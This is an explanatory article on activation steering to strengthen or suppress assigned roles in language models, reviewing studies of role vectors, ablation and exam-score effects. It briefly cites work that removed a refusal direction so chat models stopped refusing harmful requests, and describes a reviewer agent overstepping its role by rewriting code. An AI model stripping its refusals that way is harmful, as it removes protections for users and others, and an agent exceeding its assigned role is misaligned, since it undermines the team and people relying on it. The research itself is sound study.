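# Steering a language model's activations to keep or suppress an assigned role

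## What an assigned role is and how steering changes it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it writes, without changing the weights set during training. Researchers first used it on topic, mood and traits such as flattery. Since 2025 they have also used it to keep a model in a role, such as a lawyer, a code reviewer or an ordinary helpful assistant, or to push it out of one. Steering needs direct access to a model's internals, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, mostly fairly small ones, which anyone can download and run.

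### Roles and role prompts

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually starts with a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as guidelines that last for the whole conversation and take precedence over what the user writes. The paper collected 1,309 of them from official releases and public collections and identified seven topics. One was role and identity, meaning text that defines who the AI is, such as a writing tutor or a customer service representative. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports such text in over 90% of those prompts. The role is rarely the only thing a system prompt sets. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a survey of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, the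 system prompt also fixes tools, output format, refusals and legal norms.

A model's assigned role is the job or character it is told to take on, and the role prompt is the written instruction that assigns it. For example, on a team of AI agents that write software together, a code reviewer's role prompt tells it to read another agent's code and comment on it. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewer can go beyond commenting and change the code itself. Even if the new code is good, the programming agent now has a file it did not write, nobody has explained what was wrong with the old one, and two agents are doing the same job.

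Yang and colleagues study this fault, which researchers call role overstepping. A role can also fade over a long conversation, which is called role drift. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues say that an application needs a role to come out the same from run to run, stay distinct from closely related roles, and hold through every turn. The second requirement is probably the hardest for the reviewer, because a reviewer and a programmer know much the same things about code and differ in how they use that knowledge.

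A developer can assign a role through the model's input, weights or activations. A prompt takes little effort, but its effect can weaken. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change its weights, and requires examples for each role. Steering changes the activations.

### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The model passes each vector through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Later papers usually credit this term to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the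 model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. This also makes steering easy. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 13, layer 14 receives it in the same form as everything else in the stream.

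The working hypothesis in this field is that a concept such as "reviewing code" corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of all 1,600 numbers in the vector. No single number is likely to represent the concept. The vector's component along the direction is thought to track how strongly the concept is present. Steering partly tests this hypothesis, because if a direction carries the reviewer role, adding more of it should produce more reviewing.

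### Finding a direction by subtraction

The usual way to find the direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model in two contrasting conditions, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the role) − (mean activation without it)

Yang and colleagues give the model the same subtask with and without the role instruction, and record the activations at the last token of each input. Averaging over many subtasks removes most of what is specific to any one of them. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design for simpler instructions. For example, one pair of prompts asks for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, with and without a request to use the JSON data format.

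Subtraction keeps every difference between the two conditions, including those the researcher didn't intend. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking the reviewer role and the second tracking how much the text concerns the programming language Python. If the averages are (5, 4) with the role and (2, 4) without it, the difference is (3, 0), which reflects only the role. If the reviewer examples happened to contain more Python, the averages might be (5, 6) and (2, 4). The difference would then be (3, 2), and using it to steer the model toward reviewing would also steer it toward Python.

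Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of fault in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of examples came from one topic group. A mean-difference vector from the skewed set scored 0.306 on a steering benchmark, 46% below the 0.565 scored by the vector from the balanced set. The skewed vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 means the same direction. Removing the topic direction raised its score to 0.583. The researchers' proposed filter, which suppresses variation shared with other concepts, recovered most of the loss without topic labels.

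A 90% skew is extreme for most concepts, but less so for occupations. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built a chemist vector by comparing 128 prompts that a chemist would be likely to ask with 128 general ones, so the sets differ in subject as well as role. Other unintended associations are harder to foresee. Stolfo and colleagues found "Islam" and "Pakistan" among the words that their vector for "answer in Urdu" boosted most. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) likewise describes a difference-in-means vector that spans a wide, tangled range of topics.

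Careful designs reduce the differences between the conditions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ask every role the same questions, including questions from other roles' fields. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. But some differences will remain after any matching. A reviewer writes a few remarks in prose and a programmer writes a block of code, so changing the role also changes the length and format of the answer, and it is not obvious that these differences should be removed.

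### Adding, subtracting and removing

Once researchers have a vector v, they usually scale it to length 1 and apply one of three operations to an activation h. The steering strength α is a number the researcher chooses, and h·v is the component of h along v.

- Addition: h′ = h + αv
- Subtraction: h′ = h − αv
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Go back to two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and the reviewer direction v = (1, 0). The component along v is 3.

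| Operation | Result | Reviewer component |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2v | (5, 4) | 5 |
| Subtract 2v | (1, 4) | 1 |
| Ablate v | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Subtract 5v | (−2, 4) | −2 |

The second number never changes, because v is zero in that position. Subtracting 2v weakens the reviewer role, and ablation removes it. Subtracting 5v makes the first number negative, which is different from having no role.

The effect of a subtraction also depends on the starting activation. Subtracting 3v from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which has no component along v, but subtracting 3v from (1, 4) gives (−2, 4). The same strength can therefore remove the role at one token and reverse it at the next. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limits of simple addition, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Ablation adjusts to each token, and so does a rule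 that Stolfo and colleagues use for format instructions. Their rule sets the strength so that the component matches its average for inputs that contain the instruction. If that average is 3, the rule adds 2 to a component of 1 and nothing to a component of 3. Activation capping is a related method that intervenes only when the component leaves a chosen range.

The effect of reversing a steering vector depends on the contrast that produced it. Personality traits have named opposites, so *Persona Non Grata* flips the sign of the conscientiousness vector to get a persona low in conscientiousness. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) shows the same symmetry for sentiment in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, because it suppressed negative sentiment. The reversed vector had a win ratio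 of 0.72 on negative prompts and 0.21 on positive ones.

A code reviewer has no clear opposite, so the effect of subtracting the role's vector depends on how researchers built it. If they contrasted the reviewer with a programmer, subtracting a lot of the vector should push the model toward programming. If they contrasted the reviewer with the model given no role, the subtraction exaggerates whatever was stronger without the role prompt, which nobody has named or perhaps even looked at. Ablation, which sets the activations' component along the vector to zero, comes closer to removing the role, but zero may not be neutral. If the component averages 1 in ordinary text, for example, zero is below normal.

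### Where the method came from

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the result back while the model wrote. They called this activation addition, and it needed only one pair of prompts. Later that year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name and presented adding, subtracting and projecting out a vector as general tools. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), usually cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., 2024, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. Directional ablation became widely known through *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi,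 Obeso and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing one direction. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the subtraction to character traits.

Several role experiments use the persona-vector method, which *Persona Matters* (2026) describes in detail. For each trait, one system prompt encourages it and another elicits its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both prompts. Another language model, called an LLM judge, rates each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 on both. They then run these answers through the model, average the activations over the answer's tokens at each layer, and subtract one condition's averages from the other's. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) filters answers in the same way, and *The Assistant Axis*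 (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods on 275 roles.

This recipe reads the activations at a different place than Yang and colleagues do. The last token of the input reflects the instruction the model has just read, while the answer's tokens reflect how the model responded to it. When researchers read the input, a reviewer prompt contributes to the vector even if the model goes on to ignore it. When they read the answers, the judge has already removed those in which the model failed to follow the prompt.

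### Layer, position and strength

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Activations for opposite behaviours began to separate about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes abruptly. In the smaller model, activations for refusing and complying were mixed together at layer 9 but separate at layer 10. The best layer varies between vectors. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL toward the topic of weddings, steering at the first layer already had an effect, and the effect peaked at layer 6. Very late layers are close to the choice of the next word, so steering there may simply promote a particular answer letter. Potertì and colleagues, who scored multiple-choice answers,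 left out the last fifth of the layers to prevent this.

Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Potertì and colleagues add the vector at every position, including those in the prompt. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt, so the model generates the first word of its answer from an unsteered prompt. For the code reviewer, steering the prompt's tokens could change how the model processes the code under review, while steering the later tokens affects the comments as the model writes them.

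Strength is the hardest setting to get right. Activations differ in size between layers and models, so a raw value of α means little by itself, and several groups express strength as a fraction of the typical activation's size. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, tried eight strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 of that size at each of 28 layers, for a total of 224 settings. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but coherence got worse as strength rose.

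Strong steering weakens the other information in the stream. Models rescale the stream before each computation, so its effect depends mostly on the proportion between its numbers. For example, a stream of (3, 4) rescales to (0.6, 0.8). If v is (1, 0), adding 20v gives (23, 4), which rescales to about (0.99, 0.17). The second number is still 4, but the later layers now receive much less of it. In a real model, that number stands for the question, the grammar and the code under review. Strong steering also produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

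Steering too strongly toward a role can weaken the role itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. A minority of personas, mostly those concerning format and style, benefited from stronger steering. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects the layer and strength that express the trait most while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Its search tests each setting on only five questions, so the selected setting may be partly due to luck.

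### Random directions and LLM judges

Almost any large change to the residual stream alters the text, so shorter or stranger answers after steering can be mistaken for signs that the model has taken up or dropped a role. To test for this, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues replace the role vector with a random vector of the same size and compare the results. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the role vector, so it changes the activations by the same amount but adds almost none of the role. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors because a single one could give an unusual result by chance. This control cannot show whether a vector encodes the role or only its subject matter, because a vector for "legal topics" would also beat a random one on a lawyer test. To distinguish the two, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues score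 each answer against the descriptions of all six of their roles and check that the score rises mainly for the intended one.

Most of these scores come from LLM judges, because it is harder to write a program that recognises whether a paragraph reads like a code reviewer's work than one that checks whether an answer is valid JSON. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour they were steering. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had a smaller model rate role expression from 0 to 3 and, separately, coherence from 0 to 100, and took the median of three trials. Coherence needs its own score because an answer full of reviewer jargon can score well on role expression and still be useless.

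In the persona-vector recipe, the judge picks the answers used to make the vector and later grades the vector's effects, so a bias in the judge can affect both steps. Human checks are fairly reassuring about the judge's comparisons between methods. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers, and their ratings ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge's, but the study tested general concepts. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite evidence that judges are worse than humans at identifying which character is speaking, a kind of task that includes telling a lawyer from a law professor.

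## Expert role vectors and scores on test questions

Researchers can use exam questions to measure the effect of a role without an LLM judge, because every question has a known answer. If a role vector makes a model behave like a mathematician, the model might also get more mathematics questions right. In two 2025 experiments, researchers steered models toward expert roles and reported higher scores, but it is hard to tell whether the role produced the improvement.

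### What role prompts do to accuracy

Many prompting guides recommend starting with a line such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on nine open-weight models, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in many academic subjects. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

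Zheng and colleagues also calculated the score a model would get if it always used a role that led to the right answer on each question. That score was much higher, but no method of predicting the right role came near it, and most did little better than picking one at random. With 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one role will often produce the right answer by luck. A steering vector can also score well by luck when researchers try many and keep the best.

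Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert prompts helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. But when the prompt made Gemma 2 27B a narrow specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, it did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, so a prompt can change accuracy substantially without involving expertise.

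In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report an MMLU score of 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert prompt and 66.3% with a long one. On one safety benchmark, however, a "safety monitor" prompt raised the share of attacks that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that role prompts make a model concentrate on following instructions and recall facts somewhat less well. If they are right, a model can take on a role more fully and score worse, so a rise or fall in accuracy is doubtful evidence of how fully it has taken on the role.

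### Choosing one vector per role

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, built vectors for 29 occupational roles in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 role-related prompts and on 128 generic ones. For the role-related prompts, the researchers took short character descriptions from a public collection, such as a pharmaceutical chemist who analyses medical devices, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a request of under 15 words that each character would likely make.

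The model receives a chemist's question, not an instruction to be a chemist, so the vector may represent talking to a chemist as much as being one. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy, since Zheng and colleagues found that the prompt "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer".

The subtraction produces a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, and the researchers needed to choose one for each role. They took 2,457 MMLU questions in eight subjects and matched each role with a subject, such as the mathematician with mathematics, the nurse with medicine and the sheriff with politics. They used 70% of the questions as a validation set for choosing vectors and kept 30% for the final test. For each question, they compared the model's scores for A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest as its answer, so the model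 could not write out any working first.

A candidate vector qualified only if adding it raised accuracy on the validation questions in its role's own subject and ablating it lowered accuracy on them. In one of the paper's two wordings, ablation could also leave accuracy unchanged. From the candidates that qualified, the researchers chose the one that raised accuracy most when added.

For example, suppose a model gets 60 of the 200 mathematics validation questions right. A mathematician vector that raises the score to 66 when added and lowers it to 55 when ablated would pass. One that raises it to 70 when added but also to 62 when ablated would fail, despite its larger gain. The ablation check excludes vectors that raise the score whether added or ablated, but it covers only the role's own subject. A politician vector is checked on politics questions, and its effect on mathematics scores doesn't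 count.

### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The paper covers Gemma 2 9B in the most detail because that model's results correlated best with those of the other models. The researchers added each chosen vector at its own layer with a strength of 1, and ablated it at every layer. They report changes relative to the unsteered score, so a 9.5% gain in mathematics, where Gemma's baseline was 0.29, is a little under 3 percentage points.

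| Role vector | Mathematics, vector added | Mathematics, vector ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | +9.5% | −25.0% |
| Nurse | +16.7% | −5.9% |
| Geneticist | +11.9% | 0.0% |
| Lawyer | −3.6% | −7.1% |
| Politician | +4.7% | +46.4% |
| Sheriff | +1.2% | +39.3% |
| Psychologist | +4.7% | +34.5% |

Some results fit the idea that an expert role helps in its own subject. Adding a role's vector raised accuracy in that role's subject for 27 of the 29 roles. The biologist vector gave the largest gain in natural science, at 11.2%, and the psychologist vector gave the largest in psychology, at 3.1%. Roles from the matching subject also gave the largest gains in economics and in the combined electrical engineering and computer science category.

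The match between role and subject was much weaker in mathematics and medicine. The nurse, geneticist, economic researcher and biologist vectors all helped with mathematics more than the mathematician vector did. In medicine, the electrical engineer and physicist vectors each gave a 5.9% gain, while the five medical role vectors gave gains of 2.4% to 4.7%. Potertì and colleagues acknowledge these gains in other subjects and suggest that role vectors may also improve performance generally.

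### How many questions the scores cover

The paper lists 87 test questions in mathematics, but the reported changes fit the full set of 287. They come in steps of about 1.2%, which is the gain from one more correct answer if the baseline of 0.29 means 84 correct out of 287. Steps that small are impossible with 87 questions, where the baseline would mean 25 correct answers and one more would be a gain of 4%. If 287 questions were used, the mathematician vector added 8 correct answers, the nurse vector added 14, and ablating the politician vector added 39.

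The law scores have the same problem. They change in steps of 0.7%, which fits the full 200 questions, not the stated 60 test questions. The baseline of 0.69 is also impossible with 60 questions, since 41 correct answers give 0.68 and 42 give 0.70.

The reported scores therefore probably include the validation questions. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the paper describes the scores as test results. An earlier version of the paper gives the inference some support. There, Potertì and colleagues both chose and scored their vectors on all 2,457 questions. The later version reports about 70% fewer questions, yet its baselines for Qwen-7B match the earlier ones to two decimal places in seven of the eight subjects and differ by 0.01 in politics. Scoring on a random 30% of the questions would normally shift several of those baselines by a few points.

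If the scores include validation questions, the gains in each role's own subject are too high. The researchers kept the best of many candidates for each role, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Scoring that candidate again on the same questions counts the same luck again. The ablation results have a similar weakness. All 29 ablations lowered Gemma's accuracy in the role's own subject, but the selection rule already required roughly that result on 70% of the questions.

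Results in other subjects don't have this problem. The researchers chose the nurse vector using only medical questions, so its 14 extra correct answers in mathematics can't be a result of selecting it on mathematics questions. These results are therefore more trustworthy, but they are also the ones that the expert-role explanation predicts least well.

The mathematics baseline was also close to guessing. Guessing on 287 four-option questions gets about 72 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Unsteered Gemma got 84, so there was little mathematical performance for a role to improve. With the mathematician vector ablated, the score fell to about 63, below the average for guessing.

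### Whether the role caused the gains

If a vector represents a role and the role helps with a subject, adding the vector should raise the model's score in that subject and ablating it should lower the score. The mathematician vector had both effects in mathematics. But ablating it also cut Gemma's law score by 20.1% and its medicine score by 16.0%, so the model lost much more than mathematical expertise.

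The politician, sheriff and psychologist vectors fail the test, because adding any of them raised the mathematics score and so did ablating it. Ablating the politician vector raised the score by 46.4%, and adding it raised the score slightly. If a politician's way of thinking interfered with mathematics, adding the vector should have lowered the score.

A gain of 39 correct answers is too large to be due to chance, so ablating the politician vector did affect performance on these questions. Potertì and colleagues suggest that ablation can remove noise from the activations. Another possibility is that Gemma favored certain letters when forced to answer at once, and that ablation weakened this bias. Counting how often Gemma chose each letter before and after ablation would test this.

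The surprising gains in Gemma did not carry over to the other models with detailed results. Ablating the politician vector lowered the mathematics score by 7.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.4% in Qwen-7B. The nurse vector raised the mathematics score by 4.1% in Llama and lowered it by 11.7% in Qwen.

Some ablations in these two models damaged performance in general. In Llama, ablating the dentist vector cut the score in every subject by more than half, leaving accuracy between roughly 18% and 29%. In Qwen, ablating the mathematician vector cut the psychology score by 68.7% and the mathematics score by only 22.0%, mainly because mathematics was already at guessing level. After this much damage, a model has largely lost the ability to pick the right letter, so its score can't be used to tell whether it has lost a role.

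Potertì and colleagues did not include a random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of each gain comes from the role. Because they searched for the best vector, a fair control would require generating as many random vectors as there were candidates, applying the same two checks, and comparing the best vector from each set. Using only a few random vectors, chosen without a search, would make the role vectors look better than they are.

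The researchers conclude in the paper's abstract that changing activations affects results more than role prompts do, but they did not run role prompts on their own models. They relied instead on the results of Zheng and colleagues, who tested different models and did not search for the best version of each role.

In the earlier version of the paper, stronger steering gave a more role-like pattern. In Qwen-7B, a mathematician vector at strength 3 raised scores in mathematics by 25.0% and computing by 10.9%, and lowered them in psychology by 13.6% and medicine by 8.1%. That pattern could plausibly come from a mathematician role or from a vector for technical subject matter. The geneticist vector at the same strength also raised mathematics scores, by 20.8%, and lowered medicine scores, by 9.7%. Potertì and colleagues also chose these vectors using the same questions they used for scoring.

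Results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that played no part in choosing the vectors, are also favourable. Gemma's baseline score was 52%, and all five medical role vectors raised it: nurse to 53.6%, dentist to 54.0%, physician to 54.1%, surgeon to 54.4% and doctor to 55.0%. The improvement therefore probably isn't limited to MMLU. However, the researchers tried only medical roles on MedQA. The electrical engineer and physicist vectors had beaten all five on the MMLU medical questions, and if they also did so on MedQA, medical expertise would be a poor explanation for the gains.

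Potertì and colleagues also used patch scoping to check what their vectors represent. They asked the model what the symbol ♦ represents, added a role vector at strength 3, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether the answer had moved toward the role. Llama described a Unicode character when unsteered, but a small molecule or functional group with a chemist vector.

For Gemma 2 9B, the judge recognised the intended role in 371 (30%) of the 1,217 directions that had improved accuracy in the matching subject. The share was 15% to 17% in Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 6% or 7% in the two smallest models. Across all seven models it was 16%.

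The other directions may still carry the role, since patch scoping can miss a concept that is present. But the check was also lenient, because the judge looked for content related to the role's field. An answer about molecules shows that a vector carries chemistry, but not necessarily the role of chemist. Most of the directions that raised scores failed even this test, so a higher score is weak evidence that steering has reinforced the role.

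### Building a role from sparse-autoencoder features

*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to try to show what a role vector contains. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train on a language model's activations. The encoder converts each token's activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature, and it approximately rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its feature's value and adding the results. The autoencoders in this experiment had about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Many features respond to something that people can name, such as mathematics or quizzes.

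The researchers tested two roles, each with five differently worded prompts. For arithmetic questions, the model was a mathematics teacher and the user was a student. For common-sense questions, the model was a contestant in a general knowledge quiz and the user was the host.

To build a vector, Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 training questions with and without a role prompt and averaged each feature over the tokens, leaving out punctuation and very common words. They then gave each feature a score:

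score = μ + βδ

Here μ is the average increase in the feature's value when the role prompt is present, δ is the increase in how often the feature exceeds a threshold, and β sets the balance between the two. They kept the 15 features with the highest scores, multiplied each one's decoder direction by its average value under the role prompt, and added the results to get the vector s. They added s to the activation r at the last token of the input:

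r′ = r + λs

The steering strength is λ. Finally, they rescaled r′ to the length of r, so that steering changed only the activation's direction.

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on three benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems that take several steps, SVAMP contains shorter ones with misleading details, and CSQA contains five-option common-sense questions. Each prompt included zero, one or four worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The three models, three benchmarks and three example counts give 27 combinations. Steered models scored higher than the same models without a role in 25 of these and tied in the other two. They scored higher than the best of the five role prompts in 17.

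| Model and benchmark | Worked examples | No role | Best role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 0 | 37.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 1 | 79.2% | 75.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 4 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 0 | 31.9% | 27.3% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 1 | 66.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 4 | 72.2% | 73.7% | 72.7% |

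A count of wins does not show how large the differences were. With four examples, Gemma 2 9B's gain on SVAMP was one question in 1,000. With no examples, the best role prompt beat steering by 30 points, and even the worst of the five role prompts scored 63.5%. Wang and colleagues used different values of β and λ for different models, benchmarks and numbers of examples, with λ ranging from 3 to 35. They do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing these values, so some of the small gains may reflect the tuning.

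The large gains without examples may come more from the form of the answers than from better reasoning. Gemma 2 2B scored 17.2% on CSQA without examples, below the 20% expected from guessing, and a single example raised it to 56.4%. One example shows the model how to reach an answer briefly and state it clearly, but it can't teach much common sense. The researchers cut off every answer after 150 tokens and, when there were no examples, had GPT-4o extract the final choice from the model's output. An answer that ran past the limit would probably count as wrong, so steering could raise the score by making the model state its choice sooner.

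The chosen features match the role prompts. For arithmetic, they included features for mathematics, teaching and problem solving. For common-sense questions, they included features for quizzes, contestants and hosts, although the user, not the model, was the host. Hosts probably appeared because the averages covered the words of the role prompt itself, which mentions the host. Some features may therefore reflect the prompt's content rather than the model's role.

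Wang and colleagues tested lower-ranked features, but not random directions. When they replaced features 1–15 with features 6–20, Llama's gain of 7.9 points on CSQA without examples became a loss of 1.2. The choice of features clearly matters, and the few at the top of the ranking account for most of the gain. The highest-ranked feature for this task promotes words such as "quiz" and "trivia".

Steering may work largely through words like these. The researchers steered at late layers, close to where the model chooses the next word. In Gemma 2 2B they used the last layer, where a change to the final token of the question can directly affect only the first token of the answer. All five steered SVAMP answers in the paper's appendix open with a remark about mathematics. In one problem, Rebecca has 4 marbles and 15 eggs and wants to split the eggs into 3 groups. The unsteered model subtracted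 the marbles and put 11 eggs in each group. The steered model began "Mathematics is all about thinking step by step" and correctly put 5 in each. Such an opening could lead a model to work more carefully whether or not it had taken on the role of a teacher.

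## Replacing or strengthening a role prompt with a role vector

Exam scores are of little use to a developer choosing between a role prompt and a role vector. Potertì and colleagues tested no role prompts, and Wang and colleagues compared the two only on arithmetic and common-sense questions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues instead scored how clearly a model's answers expressed an occupation when the model had the role prompt, the role vector, both or neither. In single answers, the vector alone never scored higher than the prompt alone, but adding a weak vector to the prompt raised the score somewhat.

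### Building vectors for six occupations

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The six roles were a mergers and acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. The lawyer and the law professor know the same subject but use it differently. The two professors both answer in an academic way, but the law professor is more specialised.

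Each role has 15 questions from its own field, and every role answers all 90. The lawyer therefore answers the cashier's questions too, which keeps subject matter out of the vector better than comparing a chemist's questions with general ones. The researchers build each vector in five steps:

1. The model answers each question under the role prompt and again under its default prompt. Both prompts end with the same request for a short answer.
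2. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scores the role-prompted answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expresses the role. The researchers discard answers that score below 2, and any that are incoherent or repetitive.
3. For each remaining answer, they take the average activation and subtract the average for the default answer to the same question.
4. They average these differences, weighting each by its score, so an answer that scored 3 counts one and a half times as much as one that scored 2.
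5. They carry out step 4 separately for questions inside and outside the role's field, and give the two results equal weight.

The last step matters because 75 of the 90 questions lie outside any one role's field, and a plain average would give them 83% of the weight. A lawyer's answers to questions about sport show little of what distinguishes a lawyer.

The filter in step 2 probably removes few answers for lacking the role. When Qwen later answered with no role, the judge still gave at least 2 to every answer inside the role's field and to all but 0.4% of the others, so a neutral answer scores about 2.

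### Checking the vectors before using them

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each role. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the repeats were nearly identical, so the higher temperatures are a better test of consistency. At those temperatures, two extractions of the same role had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98 on Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 on Llama, depending on the role and the temperature. Every extraction was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role.

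The closest pairs of roles also had distinct vectors. At temperature 1, the average vectors for the lawyer and the law professor were 49 to 53 degrees apart on Qwen, depending on the layer, and 37 degrees apart on Llama. The two professors were 54 to 58 degrees apart on Qwen and 42 on Llama. By comparison, vectors from repeats of one role at that temperature were at most about 24 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.91).

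The researchers compared vectors built only from questions inside a role's field with vectors built only from questions outside it. On Qwen, the average similarity was 0.79 when both came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. On Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. So a role is recognisable in the activations even when the model answers unrelated questions. The exception was Llama's cashier role, where only 20% of the vectors from outside questions at temperature 1 were closest to the cashier's own in-field average.

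### The vector against the prompt in single answers

The researchers steered at layers 19 to 21 in Qwen and layer 12 in Llama. They used separate questions to find the most successful steering strength that kept answers coherent. For Qwen at temperature 1, this was 0.3 times the activations' typical size. The role prompt shifts the activations by only about a tenth of their typical size, so steering shifted them roughly three times as far.

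An answer counted as a success if the judge gave it 3 out of 3 for the role and at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, and if it contained no garbled or repetitive text. Steering worked best on Qwen at temperature 1:

| Qwen, temperature 1 | Role's own field (90 answers) | Other fields (450 answers) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 18.9% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Vector | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
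| Prompt | 80.0% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| Prompt and weak vector | 80.0% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

The role vector's effect was clearly specific to the role. The vector raised success by 22.8 percentage points, while a random vector of the same size raised it by 2.4, which is within the range of chance. Success on the other five roles' criteria fell by about two points on average, so the steered answers had not just become generally better or more confident. When the judge had to pick which of the six roles an answer sounded like, it chose the steered role 36.9% of the time, compared with 17.0% for unsteered answers.

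Overall, the vector's score was statistically indistinguishable from the prompt's, but that result depends on the mix of questions, five-sixths of which were outside the role's field. On questions inside the field, the vector did 24.4 points worse. The prompt is therefore much better for a company setting up a legal assistant, which expects mostly legal questions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest that the prompt may do better inside the field because it describes how the role reasons about that field, though they did not test this. At lower temperatures, the prompt also did better overall, by 8.5 to 10.9 points. *What Can We Actually Steer?* likewise found that prompting worked better than steering for personas, including occupations.

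The vector had little effect on Llama. The only reliable gain was 7.0 points, at temperature 0 and a strength of 0.5, and the prompt stayed 19 to 20 points ahead of the vector at every temperature. Part of the prompt's advantage was superficial, because Llama announced its role in about a quarter of its prompted answers, with a phrase such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", which makes the role easy to identify. On questions outside the role's field, the judge recognised the role 31.6 points more often with the prompt than with the vector. Leaving out the questions where either answer named the role cut that lead to 10.3 points.

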